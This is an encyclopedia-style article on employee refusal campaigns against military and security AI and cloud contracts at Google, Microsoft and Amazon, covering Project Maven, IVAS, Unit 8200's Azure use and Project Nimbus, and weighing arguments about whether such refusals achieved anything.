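# Tech-worker refusal campaigns against military and security AI contracts

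## How staff refusal works, and how Google left Project Maven in 2018

A refusal campaign is an organised effort by a company's own staff to make it drop, decline or limit a contract they object to. Since 2018, employees of several large technology companies have campaigned against selling artificial intelligence (AI) and cloud computing (computing power and storage rented in a supplier's data centres) to armed forces and security agencies. The companies have a clear commercial motive for these sales, as US federal agencies are among the largest spenders on corporate computing, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Armed forces' drones and satellites record far more imagery than their analysts can watch, and software can do the first sorting.

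Staff who object to a contract can sign an internal petition, publish an open letter, or resign and say why. They can also refuse assigned work, which puts their jobs at risk but leaves that work undone. Some have held sit-ins in company offices, and others have made the contract part of a trade union's demands.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used labour economics to explain why a large company would give way to its staff. Workers have bargaining power when a dispute would harm management and they can withstand the harm to themselves. AI specialists had this power in 2020 because they were scarce and hard to replace, so a few departures or a bad reputation among recruits hurt their employer. Google also depended on the goodwill of ordinary users far more than a firm such as Palantir, a data-analysis company with a small number of large clients, and tech workers had proved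 good at getting the press on their side. But Belfield identified factors that weakened the workers' position: there were almost no unions, non-disclosure agreements kept staff quiet even after they left, and the number of graduates in the field was growing.

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) examine the kinds of claim workers make. Their archive records over 300 collective actions in the technology industry from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 25 concerned AI, and ten of those 25 opposed particular contracts. Some workers claim that a system harms them directly, as delivery riders do when an app sends them the wrong way up a one-way street. Others claim special knowledge of its faults. The Google and Microsoft staff who opposed military contracts mostly claimed a say over the product of their labour. Managers find this claim the easiest to reject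 because the product usually belongs to the employer by law. The archive relies on press reports, mainly in English, so it misses campaigns that succeeded or failed without coverage and cannot give a success rate.

### What Google supplied

Bob Work, then US deputy defence secretary, started Project Maven in April 2017. The programme used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that the programme's first task was to help analysts who had more video than they could study. It later supported targeting as well.

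Google won its part of the work in September 2017. Its engineers were to build software that detected and classified objects in the footage, with limited tracking. In October, a team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would begin testing the software in June 2018. The contract ran through a Virginia company, ECS Federal, and did not name Google as a direct supplier. Under its terms, neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent.

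Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the Maven contract was worth $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported higher figures. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, had written that the whole deal was worth between $25 million and $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and that as the programme grew the spend was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took the last figure as revenue that Google expected for itself, but Black's wording could also refer to the Pentagon's planned spending on the whole programme. Beyond the fee, Black connected Maven with the Pentagon's coming move to cloud computing, a far larger business opportunity, and called the fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless".

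In the same exchange, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if journalists began writing that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Li called the subject "red meat to the media". Google's managers thus knew of this risk about half a year before any employee signed a petition.

### The campaign of spring 2018

Most employees outside the cloud division knew nothing about the contract until late February 2018, when questions began to circulate on internal message boards. The news sites Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in March. Google responded that the software flagged unclassified images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

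Google staff opened their letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by stating their belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". They demanded that Google cancel Project Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also rejected in advance the defence that the military, not Google, would decide how to use the software. According to the text in the Software Ethics Casebook, they wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

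Reports of the number of signatures differ mainly because the number grew. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported more than 3,100 on 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers. Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 by mid-May, and Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported more than 4,000 on 2 June. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list 5,000. Bloomberg estimated that 4,000 signers made up only about 5 per cent of full-time staff.

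Early in 2018, nine software engineers in the cloud division had already gone further by refusing to work on a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of a network. Government agencies that hold secret data tend to require it. Amazon and Microsoft were certified for such work and Google was not, so the refusal affected Google's chances of winning classified contracts beyond Maven. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to the engineers and said the company would postpone the feature. Another said only that the group had reduced the feature's scope.

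The air gap was not hard to build, and Google could have given the job to other engineers, so scarce skill explains little of what the nine achieved. Their example may have mattered more. Current and former employees described the refusal to Bloomberg as a catalyst for the larger protest. Jack Poulson is a partisan witness, having left Google in 2018 over a different project, but his account in *Legislators should support whistle-blower protections to prevent limitations on collective action* (Poulson, 2019) matches theirs.

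Academics outside Google also supported the staff. They signed a letter calling on Google to end the contract, to commit not to develop military technologies, and not to use the personal data it collects for military purposes. The letter had more than 700 academic signatories by 1 June and more than 1,000 by the summer. They were concerned partly with whom Google answers to, and wrote that a company with users all over the world was entering a "dangerous alliance" with one country's military.

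About a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google in protest against a business decision. The reasons went beyond drones, and several employees said that executives had become less open about contested decisions and less willing to listen. One "could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google" and so saw no reason to stay. Losing a dozen people matters little to a company of Google's size, but remarks like that one, repeated to friends in a small profession, can make recruiting harder, which is the problem Belfield describes.

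On 1 June 2018, Greene told the cloud division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". A week later, she admitted in an internal note that the $9 million figure was wrong, and said that an earlier correction would have leaked and started another round of press coverage.

The concession was narrower than either demand. Greene did not rule out other military contracts involving AI, The Intercept reported the same day, and Google kept working on Maven until the 18-month contract ran out in March 2019, then did not renew it. When the contract ended, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company would take over the work and would run some of it on Google's basic cloud service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

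Still, the decision is hard to explain without the campaign. Google had spent three months defending the contract, its sales team saw Maven as the way into a much larger market, and no technical failure or dispute with the Pentagon had come to light. As Belfield reads it, management and the government had thought only the two of them had to agree, then found that they also needed the employees' consent.

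### The AI Principles and the way back to defence work

On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles. Google set out seven objectives, such as social benefit, safety testing and accountability to people, and then four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
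- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Directly underneath, Google said it would continue working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

This partly met the staff's second demand, but the wording left much open. Google had always described Maven as a tool that flagged images for human review. On that description, its main purpose was not to injure anyone, so the new rules would arguably have allowed it. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, doubted whether the principles were enough to keep Google out of similar programmes. The company interpreted its own rules, and no outside body could enforce them.

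The AI Principles had their first public test in October 2018, over the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years for a single cloud system to hold much of the Pentagon's data, including classified data. Google dropped out days before bids were due. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*, it said that it could not be sure the contract would fit the AI Principles and that parts of the work lay outside its government certifications. It added that it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had divided the contract among several suppliers.

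The missing certifications were a real obstacle, and the nine engineers had probably helped to keep it in place, since the air gap was a critical part of what Amazon and Microsoft had built to qualify. Google's willingness to bid for portions of the contract suggests that ethics was not its only concern, although it may have meant to choose portions that its rules allowed. Black, the same sales executive, said that week that Google was "heavily pursuing" other Pentagon contracts open to more than one supplier (Edwards, 2018).

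Google still pursued Pentagon contracts after leaving Project Maven. In 2020 it hired Josh Marcuse from the Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon's panel of technology advisers, and signed a cybersecurity deal with another Pentagon unit. The Pentagon had awarded its JEDI cloud contract to Microsoft in 2019, but scrapped it in July 2021 after years of wrangling (Nix and Capaccio, 2021). When Google sought the replacement contract that autumn, the 800-member Alphabet Workers Union promised to fight the bid. According to Fortune (2021), stopping the contract this time could take a bigger outcry than the one in 2018. Google won a share of the contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and Copp and O'Brien (2022) put its total value at $9 billion.

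In February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles and removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted a little under seven years. By 2026 Google had supplied its Gemini models to a Pentagon workforce of three million, according to The Next Web, and had agreed to their use on classified networks.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, explained the change in Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened the staff, companies hope that AI may replace some engineers, and Google has restricted internal discussion. Belfield had written that future campaigns would depend on the scarcity of AI talent and the cohesion of the people who have it. In 2020, the worry was that universities would train too many specialists. Few people then expected the employers' own products to reduce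 the need for engineers, but this has the same effect on bargaining power.

### Did refusal change anything for the Pentagon?

The replacement objection is that refusal changes nothing because another supplier takes the work. Maven is a very good test of this objection because the programme continued after Google left and its later history is fairly well known.

There was never much doubt that others could do the job. Black had described the original competition as a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", and Amazon was already running some Maven workloads when Google signed. Google also said that it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have kept using without Google's help. After the withdrawal Microsoft began related work in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, for about $30 million and $20 million, according to contracts that Poulson later found and Data Center Dynamics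 described. Palantir became the main industrial partner. It stepped in shortly after Google left, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, recounts in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

The programme has since grown far beyond image labelling. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, combines drone and satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. A user can pick a target that the software has detected, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people in a US Army corps used it to match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. According to Tom's Hardware, Palantir's Maven contract began at $480 million in May 2024 and had a ceiling of $1.3 billion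 a year later. The system had over 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, but only by extrapolating from Palantir's own claim that the user base doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the White House count after 38 days at over 13,000. Officers are supposed to review every target, but critics fear that at that speed the review becomes a formality. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. It is unclear whether AI played any part; officials have blamed human error and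 outdated intelligence maps.

The replacement objection is right about Maven if we judge it by what the Pentagon can now do. The people who signed the 2018 letter did not want this system to exist, and it is now in place on a scale that few of them could have imagined.

There is little evidence that refusal delayed Maven or raised its price, two arguments its defenders can make. Google kept working until March 2019 and helped with the handover, and Microsoft was at work within the year. Microsoft and Amazon together received more than the $25 million to $30 million of the 2017 deal, but their contracts covered different work over a different period, so the comparison doesn't show whether refusal raised the price. The argument about delay would be stronger where only one or two companies can supply the product.

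The argument from norms holds up better, at least for a time. A refusal may change what other people in the industry consider acceptable, even if the work goes ahead. Belfield judged in 2020 that activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and technology firms. The effect has proved temporary, though Google kept a public rule against weapons work for more than six years. The norm spread more among employees than among companies. Microsoft staff who wrote against their firm's JEDI bid in October 2018 named the Google protesters as an example, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that year that the company wanted the US military to have the nation's best technology, including Microsoft's.

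Many of the staff gave complicity as their reason for objecting. An engineer who refuses on this ground claims only that they should not help build a targeting system. That claim is unaffected by whether someone else is willing to build it, much as it would be for a doctor who declines to attend an execution. Personal complicity is a good reason to resign or refuse an assignment, but the campaign wanted Google as a whole to give up the contract, against the wishes of colleagues who were content to do the work. Justifying that requires a further argument about what the company owes its users or the people under the drones, and the academics' letter came closer to providing one than the staff's did.

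### The argument about rival states

The Pentagon's case in 2018 rested on competition between states. Its Defense Innovation Board compared the race to adopt AI with the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. By that reasoning, a leading AI company that withholds its work gives a rival time to catch up. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, which was competing for the same contracts, said that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, "this country is going to be in trouble". Google's withdrawal caused enough anger in Washington that Pichai met senior defence officials that autumn to calm things down, but the distrust lasted.

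Critics sharpened the complaint by pointing to Dragonfly, a search engine Google was developing for China at the same time, which would comply with the Communist Party's censorship. They asked how Google's principles could rule out a Pentagon contract but permit Dragonfly (Detrick, 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*). This is a fair criticism of Google's management but not of the staff, who also wrote an open letter against Dragonfly, the project that led Poulson to resign.

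The argument about rivals is also hard to reconcile with the replacement objection, although the same people often make both. If another supplier takes over at once, refusal hardly weakens the United States against China. If refusal did set the country back, then it had an effect, and the dispute is over whether that effect was good. A critic could hold both views by arguing that Google's engineers were so much better than their successors that the work suffered even though it continued. That was a reasonable fear in 2018, but Maven's record since then gives it little support.

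## Microsoft: the Army headset and the Israeli military's cloud

Microsoft, unlike Google, told its staff that it would keep selling to the military. In October 2018, while some employees objected to its bid for the JEDI cloud contract, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, took questions at a monthly staff meeting. Smith set out their position the next day in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). He argued that elected and judicial authorities control the military, and that a company that left this market would have less say in how the military used AI. Employees who did not want to work on a particular project could look for another job at Microsoft, with help from its personnel department.

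### The Army headset

A month later the US Army awarded Microsoft a $479 million contract for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a combat headset that is based on Microsoft's HoloLens and lays computer images over the wearer's view. The Army could eventually buy up to 100,000 headsets, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Gizmodo. Google had described Maven as "non-offensive", but Microsoft could hardly say the same of IVAS, because the contract's stated objective was a single device that soldiers could use to fight, rehearse and train, and that gave them "increased lethality, mobility, and situational awareness".

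On 22 February 2019 a group calling itself Microsoft Workers 4 Good released an open letter to Nadella and Smith, which Axios (2019) printed in full. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," the signers wrote, "and we demand a say in how our work is used." According to Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019), they demanded that Microsoft cancel IVAS, stop developing any weapons technology and say so in a public policy, and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce that policy.

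O'Brien's *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* (2019) reported more than 50 signatures on the letter on the first day, while the organisers claimed over 100, according to Truthdig's *Microsoft Workers Demand End to Army Contract in Powerful Letter*. Four days later, Opinio Juris' *Microsoft’s Moral Abdication* (2019) put the number at nearly 100. Microsoft had about 130,000 employees, so fewer than one in a thousand had signed, compared with about 5 per cent for Google's letter.

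The signers had a good answer to the offer of other work. Engineers had built HoloLens believing it would help people design buildings and cars, and the Army contract came later. Moving to another team does not remove the code they had already written from the product, and staff can avoid a military project only if they are told it is one.

Nadella refused within days, telling CNN that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. The company conceded none of the three demands, and the campaign had little leverage to force it to. Few employees had signed, the contract was already public, and Microsoft had sold to the Pentagon for four decades, so it had no reputation for staying out of war that the news could damage.

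In March 2021 the Army moved IVAS into production under an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, for more than 120,000 headsets. The Pentagon's inspector general warned in April 2022 that the Army could waste the whole sum on a device that soldiers might not want to use. In tests that year soldiers suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Of those who reported discomfort, more than 80 per cent had symptoms within three hours, according to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's test report. One tester complained that the display's glow, visible from far away, would have got the wearers killed. Congress then turned down the Army's request for $400 million to buy more headsets and gave it $40 million to develop a better version.

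Microsoft stopped making the HoloLens 2 in 2024. In February 2025 it announced that Anduril, a defence technology company, would take over IVAS, and the Army approved the transfer that April. In September 2025 the Army paid Anduril and a smaller company, Rivet, to build prototypes of a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command.

Technical trouble explains Microsoft's exit far better than the protest does. The company accepted the much larger production deal two years after the letter, and gave up the headset only after poor tests, a cut in funding and the end of its own consumer device. It also stayed on as the cloud supplier for Anduril's work on the headset, which suggests that it did not object to the military use. The staff's first demand was met six years late, for reasons unrelated to their protest.

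### No Azure for Apartheid

Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service. In May 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, employees circulated an internal petition called "No Azure for Apartheid", according to Common Dreams. It grew into a campaign for Microsoft to end all ties with the Israeli military. Hossam Nasr, a founder of the campaign and an engineer who had worked on Azure, helped organise an unauthorised vigil at the company's headquarters in late October 2024 for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, Nasr recounts being fired by phone the next day, effective immediately. Microsoft also dismissed a second organiser.

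The protests became more disruptive in 2025. Two employees interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations in April, and both had left the company within days. In May an engineer shouted at Nadella during the keynote at Microsoft's annual developer conference and lost their job. That month Microsoft said a first review had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. The campaign asked for the full report, and Nasr told Fortune that the statement was a "PR stunt".

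On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners published an investigation into Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency. The partners' version, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, reports that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. After the unit's commander met Nadella in late 2021, Microsoft engineers helped build a separate area within Azure where it could keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Its stated aim was to store "a million calls an hour". Three Israeli intelligence sources said that officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

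The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked company documents. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The company replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians through its services and Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting.

On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms of service prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. Protesters set up camp at the headquarters a few days later, paddled kayaks past executives' waterfront homes and held a sit-in inside Smith's office. Microsoft fired four workers over that summer's protests.

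On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, with their cloud storage and AI services, for one unit of the ministry. Its cybersecurity work for Israel and most of its other business with the military would continue. Nasr told AP News, in *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), that the vast majority of the contract remained intact. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which supports a shareholder proposal on the issue, gives an earlier count of at least 635 active Microsoft subscriptions held by the Israeli military.

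By then the unit had probably already moved the recordings. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's story, reports that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and was moved out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the replacement objection fits this case even better than it fit Maven, because the customer had left before the supplier refused.

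### What made Microsoft act

The campaign and its supporters claim credit for the result. Progressive International's *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (2025) calls it a direct concession to staff who had risked their jobs. Nasr told KIRO 7, in *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026), that the result was "validation that direct action works".

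The dates do not fit that account well. Fifteen months of petitions and interruptions had led to one review, which cleared the company, whereas Microsoft cut the unit off seven weeks after the Guardian's article. Microsoft also opened the second review before the encampment and the sit-in began, so those protests cannot have prompted it, although they may have affected how quickly the company acted. Smith thanked the Guardian and did not credit the protesters, but this is weak evidence because a company that has just dismissed people for a sit-in has a strong reason not to say that sit-ins work.

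A cloud supplier also has a practical reason to depend on outsiders for evidence. Microsoft's policy is not to open its customers' files, so the reviewers used only its own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. Staff without access to the unit's files could not have proved the charge either, however many of them signed. Some Microsoft insiders helped by talking to reporters, but nothing public connects them with the campaign. If employees made a decisive contribution, it may have been through leaks.

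The terms of service determined how far the decision went. They had been in force throughout and had stopped nothing, but once the evidence was public, Microsoft could cite them as a reason to act that applied to every customer, without taking a position on the war. The campaign wanted an end to all military business, but the terms also gave Microsoft a reason to withdraw only what it could connect to a breach. IVAS involved no such breach, because the Army had ordered a headset that makes soldiers more lethal and Microsoft had agreed to supply it.

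Investors and European law added to the pressure. In July, sixty shareholders with $80 million of stock had asked for a review of how the company checks for misuse. Because the recordings were in the Netherlands, Microsoft also faced possible legal trouble in Europe, a risk Israel's justice ministry had identified in 2022. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* names the press investigation, the protests and pressure on the board together. Most likely, Microsoft would not have acted without the investigation, and staff protest made the findings harder to ignore. It is hard to be more precise about the staff's influence.

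### After the cut-off

The consequences inside Microsoft went further than many people expected in September 2025. In May 2026 the head of its Israeli sales office left after an internal inquiry into the office's dealings with the defence ministry. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that several managers responsible for governance had also left, and that Microsoft France was temporarily running the office. The ministry's contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want a smaller one. Military units have already moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as office software.

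In June 2026 Microsoft closed the matter with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The factual findings had not changed, and the company confirmed that it still sold the ministry software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation. It promised stricter checks before signing national-security contracts and closer scrutiny of employees who hold foreign security clearances. Staff can now use a channel called Trusted Technology Review to report suspected misuse of the company's technology, anonymously if they wish. The channel falls well short of the enforceable outside board that the IVAS signers wanted, but it gives employees a recognised way to report the kind of concern that some had lost their jobs for raising.

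Critics were not satisfied. EFF, a US digital-rights group, had joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in May to ask for the full findings. The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the stored data and that the summary left out the departures in Israel. No Azure for Apartheid disrupted the company's developer conference again that week and called the inquiry a "sham" (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*). Later in June, a worker at one of Microsoft's data centres in northern Italy resigned and emailed thousands of colleagues to say why (Domani, *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft*).

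The investors have made steadier progress than the staff. Their proposal for a report on human-rights checks won more than 26 per cent of the vote at the 2025 annual meeting, and shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December 2026. Its sponsors now hold more than $300 million of stock, almost four times as much as the year before.

### Should engineers have a say in defence?

Nadella and Smith's 2018 argument is a problem for every refusal campaign, because voters in a democracy choose the people who decide on defence, and nobody elected the engineers. In remarks carried by MacSurfer late that year, Smith said military AI was a concern for the whole public, "not just young people" on the West Coast. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska go further in their 2025 book *The Technological Republic*, arguing that Silicon Valley owes its rise to the American state and that its engineers have a duty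 to help defend the country. Their conclusion may be right, but they have a commercial interest in it, since both are executives of Palantir, which took over much of Maven.

The people who sign may not speak for their colleagues either. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a survey of 160 US AI professionals. About three quarters were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and respondents were more willing when the purpose was humanitarian. In 2022 the research organisation RAND published a survey of software engineers at large technology companies and defence contractors, and of graduates of leading computer science departments. It found no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the military, but about a third of respondents at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

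These figures are evidence against the claim that tech workers as a whole reject defence work. They also suggest that signatures are a poor measure of opinion, since a third of engineers is a far larger group than the handful who signed the IVAS letter, and signing has risks that answering a survey does not. Both surveys predate the war in Gaza, and CSET's sample is small.

A company that declines to sell something to an elected government is not vetoing its policy. A government that wants a headset can buy it from another company or build it, and in some circumstances US law lets it compel a firm to give defence orders priority. Winning an election gives it the right to decide what the army should have, which is different from a right to any particular company's help. Smith made much the same point when he explained the cut-off to staff in September 2025, saying that Microsoft "is not a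 government or a country" and that, like every company, it chooses what to offer its customers. If executives can legitimately make that choice, it is hard to see why employees can't legitimately ask them to.

The reply is weaker where there are few suppliers. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, observed after the cut-off that private companies now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance programmes, and that governments' dependence gives the companies a new power to regulate. If all the large cloud companies refused together, they would come close to having a veto, and it would be fair to ask who had given them that power. Microsoft's refusal was far from a veto because it acted alone and Amazon was apparently ready to take the data.

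Civilian control is also a poor answer to the complaint about Unit 8200. Smith was writing about the US military and the American institutions that oversee it. The Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls the unit recorded cannot vote in Israel's national elections, so they could not have changed the policy that way.

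## Project Nimbus: protest, dismissal and labour law at Google and Amazon

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because its standard terms of service applied to the Israeli military. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that option in 2021, when they won Project Nimbus, a joint $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government.

### The contract

Nimbus lets Israeli public bodies store data and run software in data centres that Google and Amazon built in Israel. It also gives them machine-learning tools and an online store of other firms' programs. Customers include the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and the Ministry of Defense. Bodies on a government list must buy any cloud services they need from Google or Amazon unless two procurement committees grant an exemption. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*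 (2024) identified two state-owned arms makers on that list, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI).

Google maintains that ministries use its ordinary commercial cloud, and that the contract is not meant for secret or highly sensitive material, or for military computing tied to weapons or intelligence. Its spokesperson repeated this when asked about the arms makers. But TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* describes a draft contract from March 2024 in which Google billed the defence ministry more than $1 million for help in giving more military units access to its cloud. The draft did not specify any military application, and TIME found no evidence that the army used Google's cloud to choose targets.

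The evidence about Amazon is more direct. Company files obtained for The Intercept's *As Israel Bombed Gaza, Amazon Did Business With Its Bomb-Makers* (2025) show that Amazon sold to both arms makers in 2024 and 2025. Rafael bought access to language models, including Anthropic's Claude, but the files do not show how it used them. Amazon declined to comment. Google's statement about the contract's purpose may be accurate, but a contract to provide computing to a whole state will also provide it to the army.

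In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents in a joint investigation that The Wire republished. According to the documents, the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaks their terms of service. A company that imposed restrictions would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Another clause reportedly requires a coded payment to Israel if a foreign court secretly orders either company to hand over Israeli data. The amount is based on the country's dialling code (1,000 shekels for the United States). Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and the finance ministry denied compelling anyone to break the law.

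The first clause matters most for a refusal campaign. Israeli officials had worried that the companies might withdraw services under pressure from employees or shareholders, and they wrote the contract to prevent it. Google had left Maven by letting an 18-month contract expire, whereas staff opposing Nimbus were asking it to break a seven-year contract and pay for doing so.

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) reports that in January 2021, before Google took on the contract, its staff warned that it would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. A human-rights consultancy that Google had hired advised withholding AI and machine learning from the Israeli military. Google also expected its Israeli data centre to bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to private firms. A later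 internal report warned that Israel could extend the contract up to 23 years and that Google would have little scope to leave. Google still maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, but The Intercept (2024) reported that Israel and Google had agreed an "adjusted" version of those terms, which remains secret.

### No Tech for Apartheid

Opposition inside the companies began almost at once. The parties signed the contract during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, and more than 250 Google workers wrote to Sundar Pichai demanding that he condemn the Israeli attacks, as Waging Nonviolence (2022) recounts. That October, Google and Amazon workers published an open letter in the Guardian calling on both companies to pull out of Nimbus. They left their names off for fear of retaliation.

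The campaign that grew from this, No Tech for Apartheid, had backing from two outside groups, Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change. By January 2024 it claimed that more than 1,100 Google and Amazon workers had signed its petition, according to KQED's *Protesting 'Project Nimbus'*. Google answered that the organisers "largely don't work at Google". Most people at a San Francisco protest in December 2023 were outsiders, though some were Google engineers.

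The first departures were individual. Ariel Koren, a marketing manager, resigned in 2022 and accused Google of retaliating against her for opposing the contract. Fortune (2022) reported that Google denied this and that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law in private companies, investigated and dismissed the case. On 4 March 2024 Eddie Hatfield, a 23-year-old cloud engineer, interrupted a speech in New York by the head of Google Israel and shouted, "I refuse to build technology that powers genocide, apartheid, or surveillance" (Perrigo, 2024, *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*). Google fired Hatfield that month, and two other workers resigned over Nimbus.

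On 16 April 2024 more than 100 people protested at Google's offices in New York, Sunnyvale and Seattle. In Sunnyvale about 20 employees entered the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who was away, and hung up banners. In New York they occupied a common area, let a 15-foot banner down a staircase and played Uno. Most left when security told them to. Police arrested the nine who stayed, five in California and four in New York, after sit-ins that lasted up to ten hours. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and more in the following weeks, about 50 by the organisers' count. An Associated Press report in Claims Journal gives 50 as the number dismissed or placed on leave.

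Google and the protesters disagree about what happened at the sit-ins and who took part. Google said protesters had physically impeded colleagues' work and kept them from reaching its facilities. In a statement to HR Dive's sister publication, it added that they had made others feel "threatened and unsafe", and that it had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that everyone it dismissed took part in disruption inside its buildings. *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024) reports one worker's account that the protesters obstructed nobody and left as soon as they were asked. Others said that Google had dismissed people who stood outside, and No Tech for Apartheid said some of those dismissed had not directly taken part in the sit-ins.

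The claim that everyone left when asked cannot be true of the nine people police removed. Google's claim about the other dismissals is harder to check, because the company has not published its investigations and security staff scanned only some of the protesters' badges.

A month later, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed a more cautious letter. They avoided naming any country and appealed to the AI Principles. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate military use of the laboratory's technology, end military clients' access to it and set up a body to keep such clients out. DeepMind's founders had obtained a promise against military use when they sold the laboratory to Google in 2014. At a staff meeting in June, DeepMind's chief operating officer said that it would not build AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that customers had to follow Google's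 terms. TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* reported that Google had met none of the demands by August.

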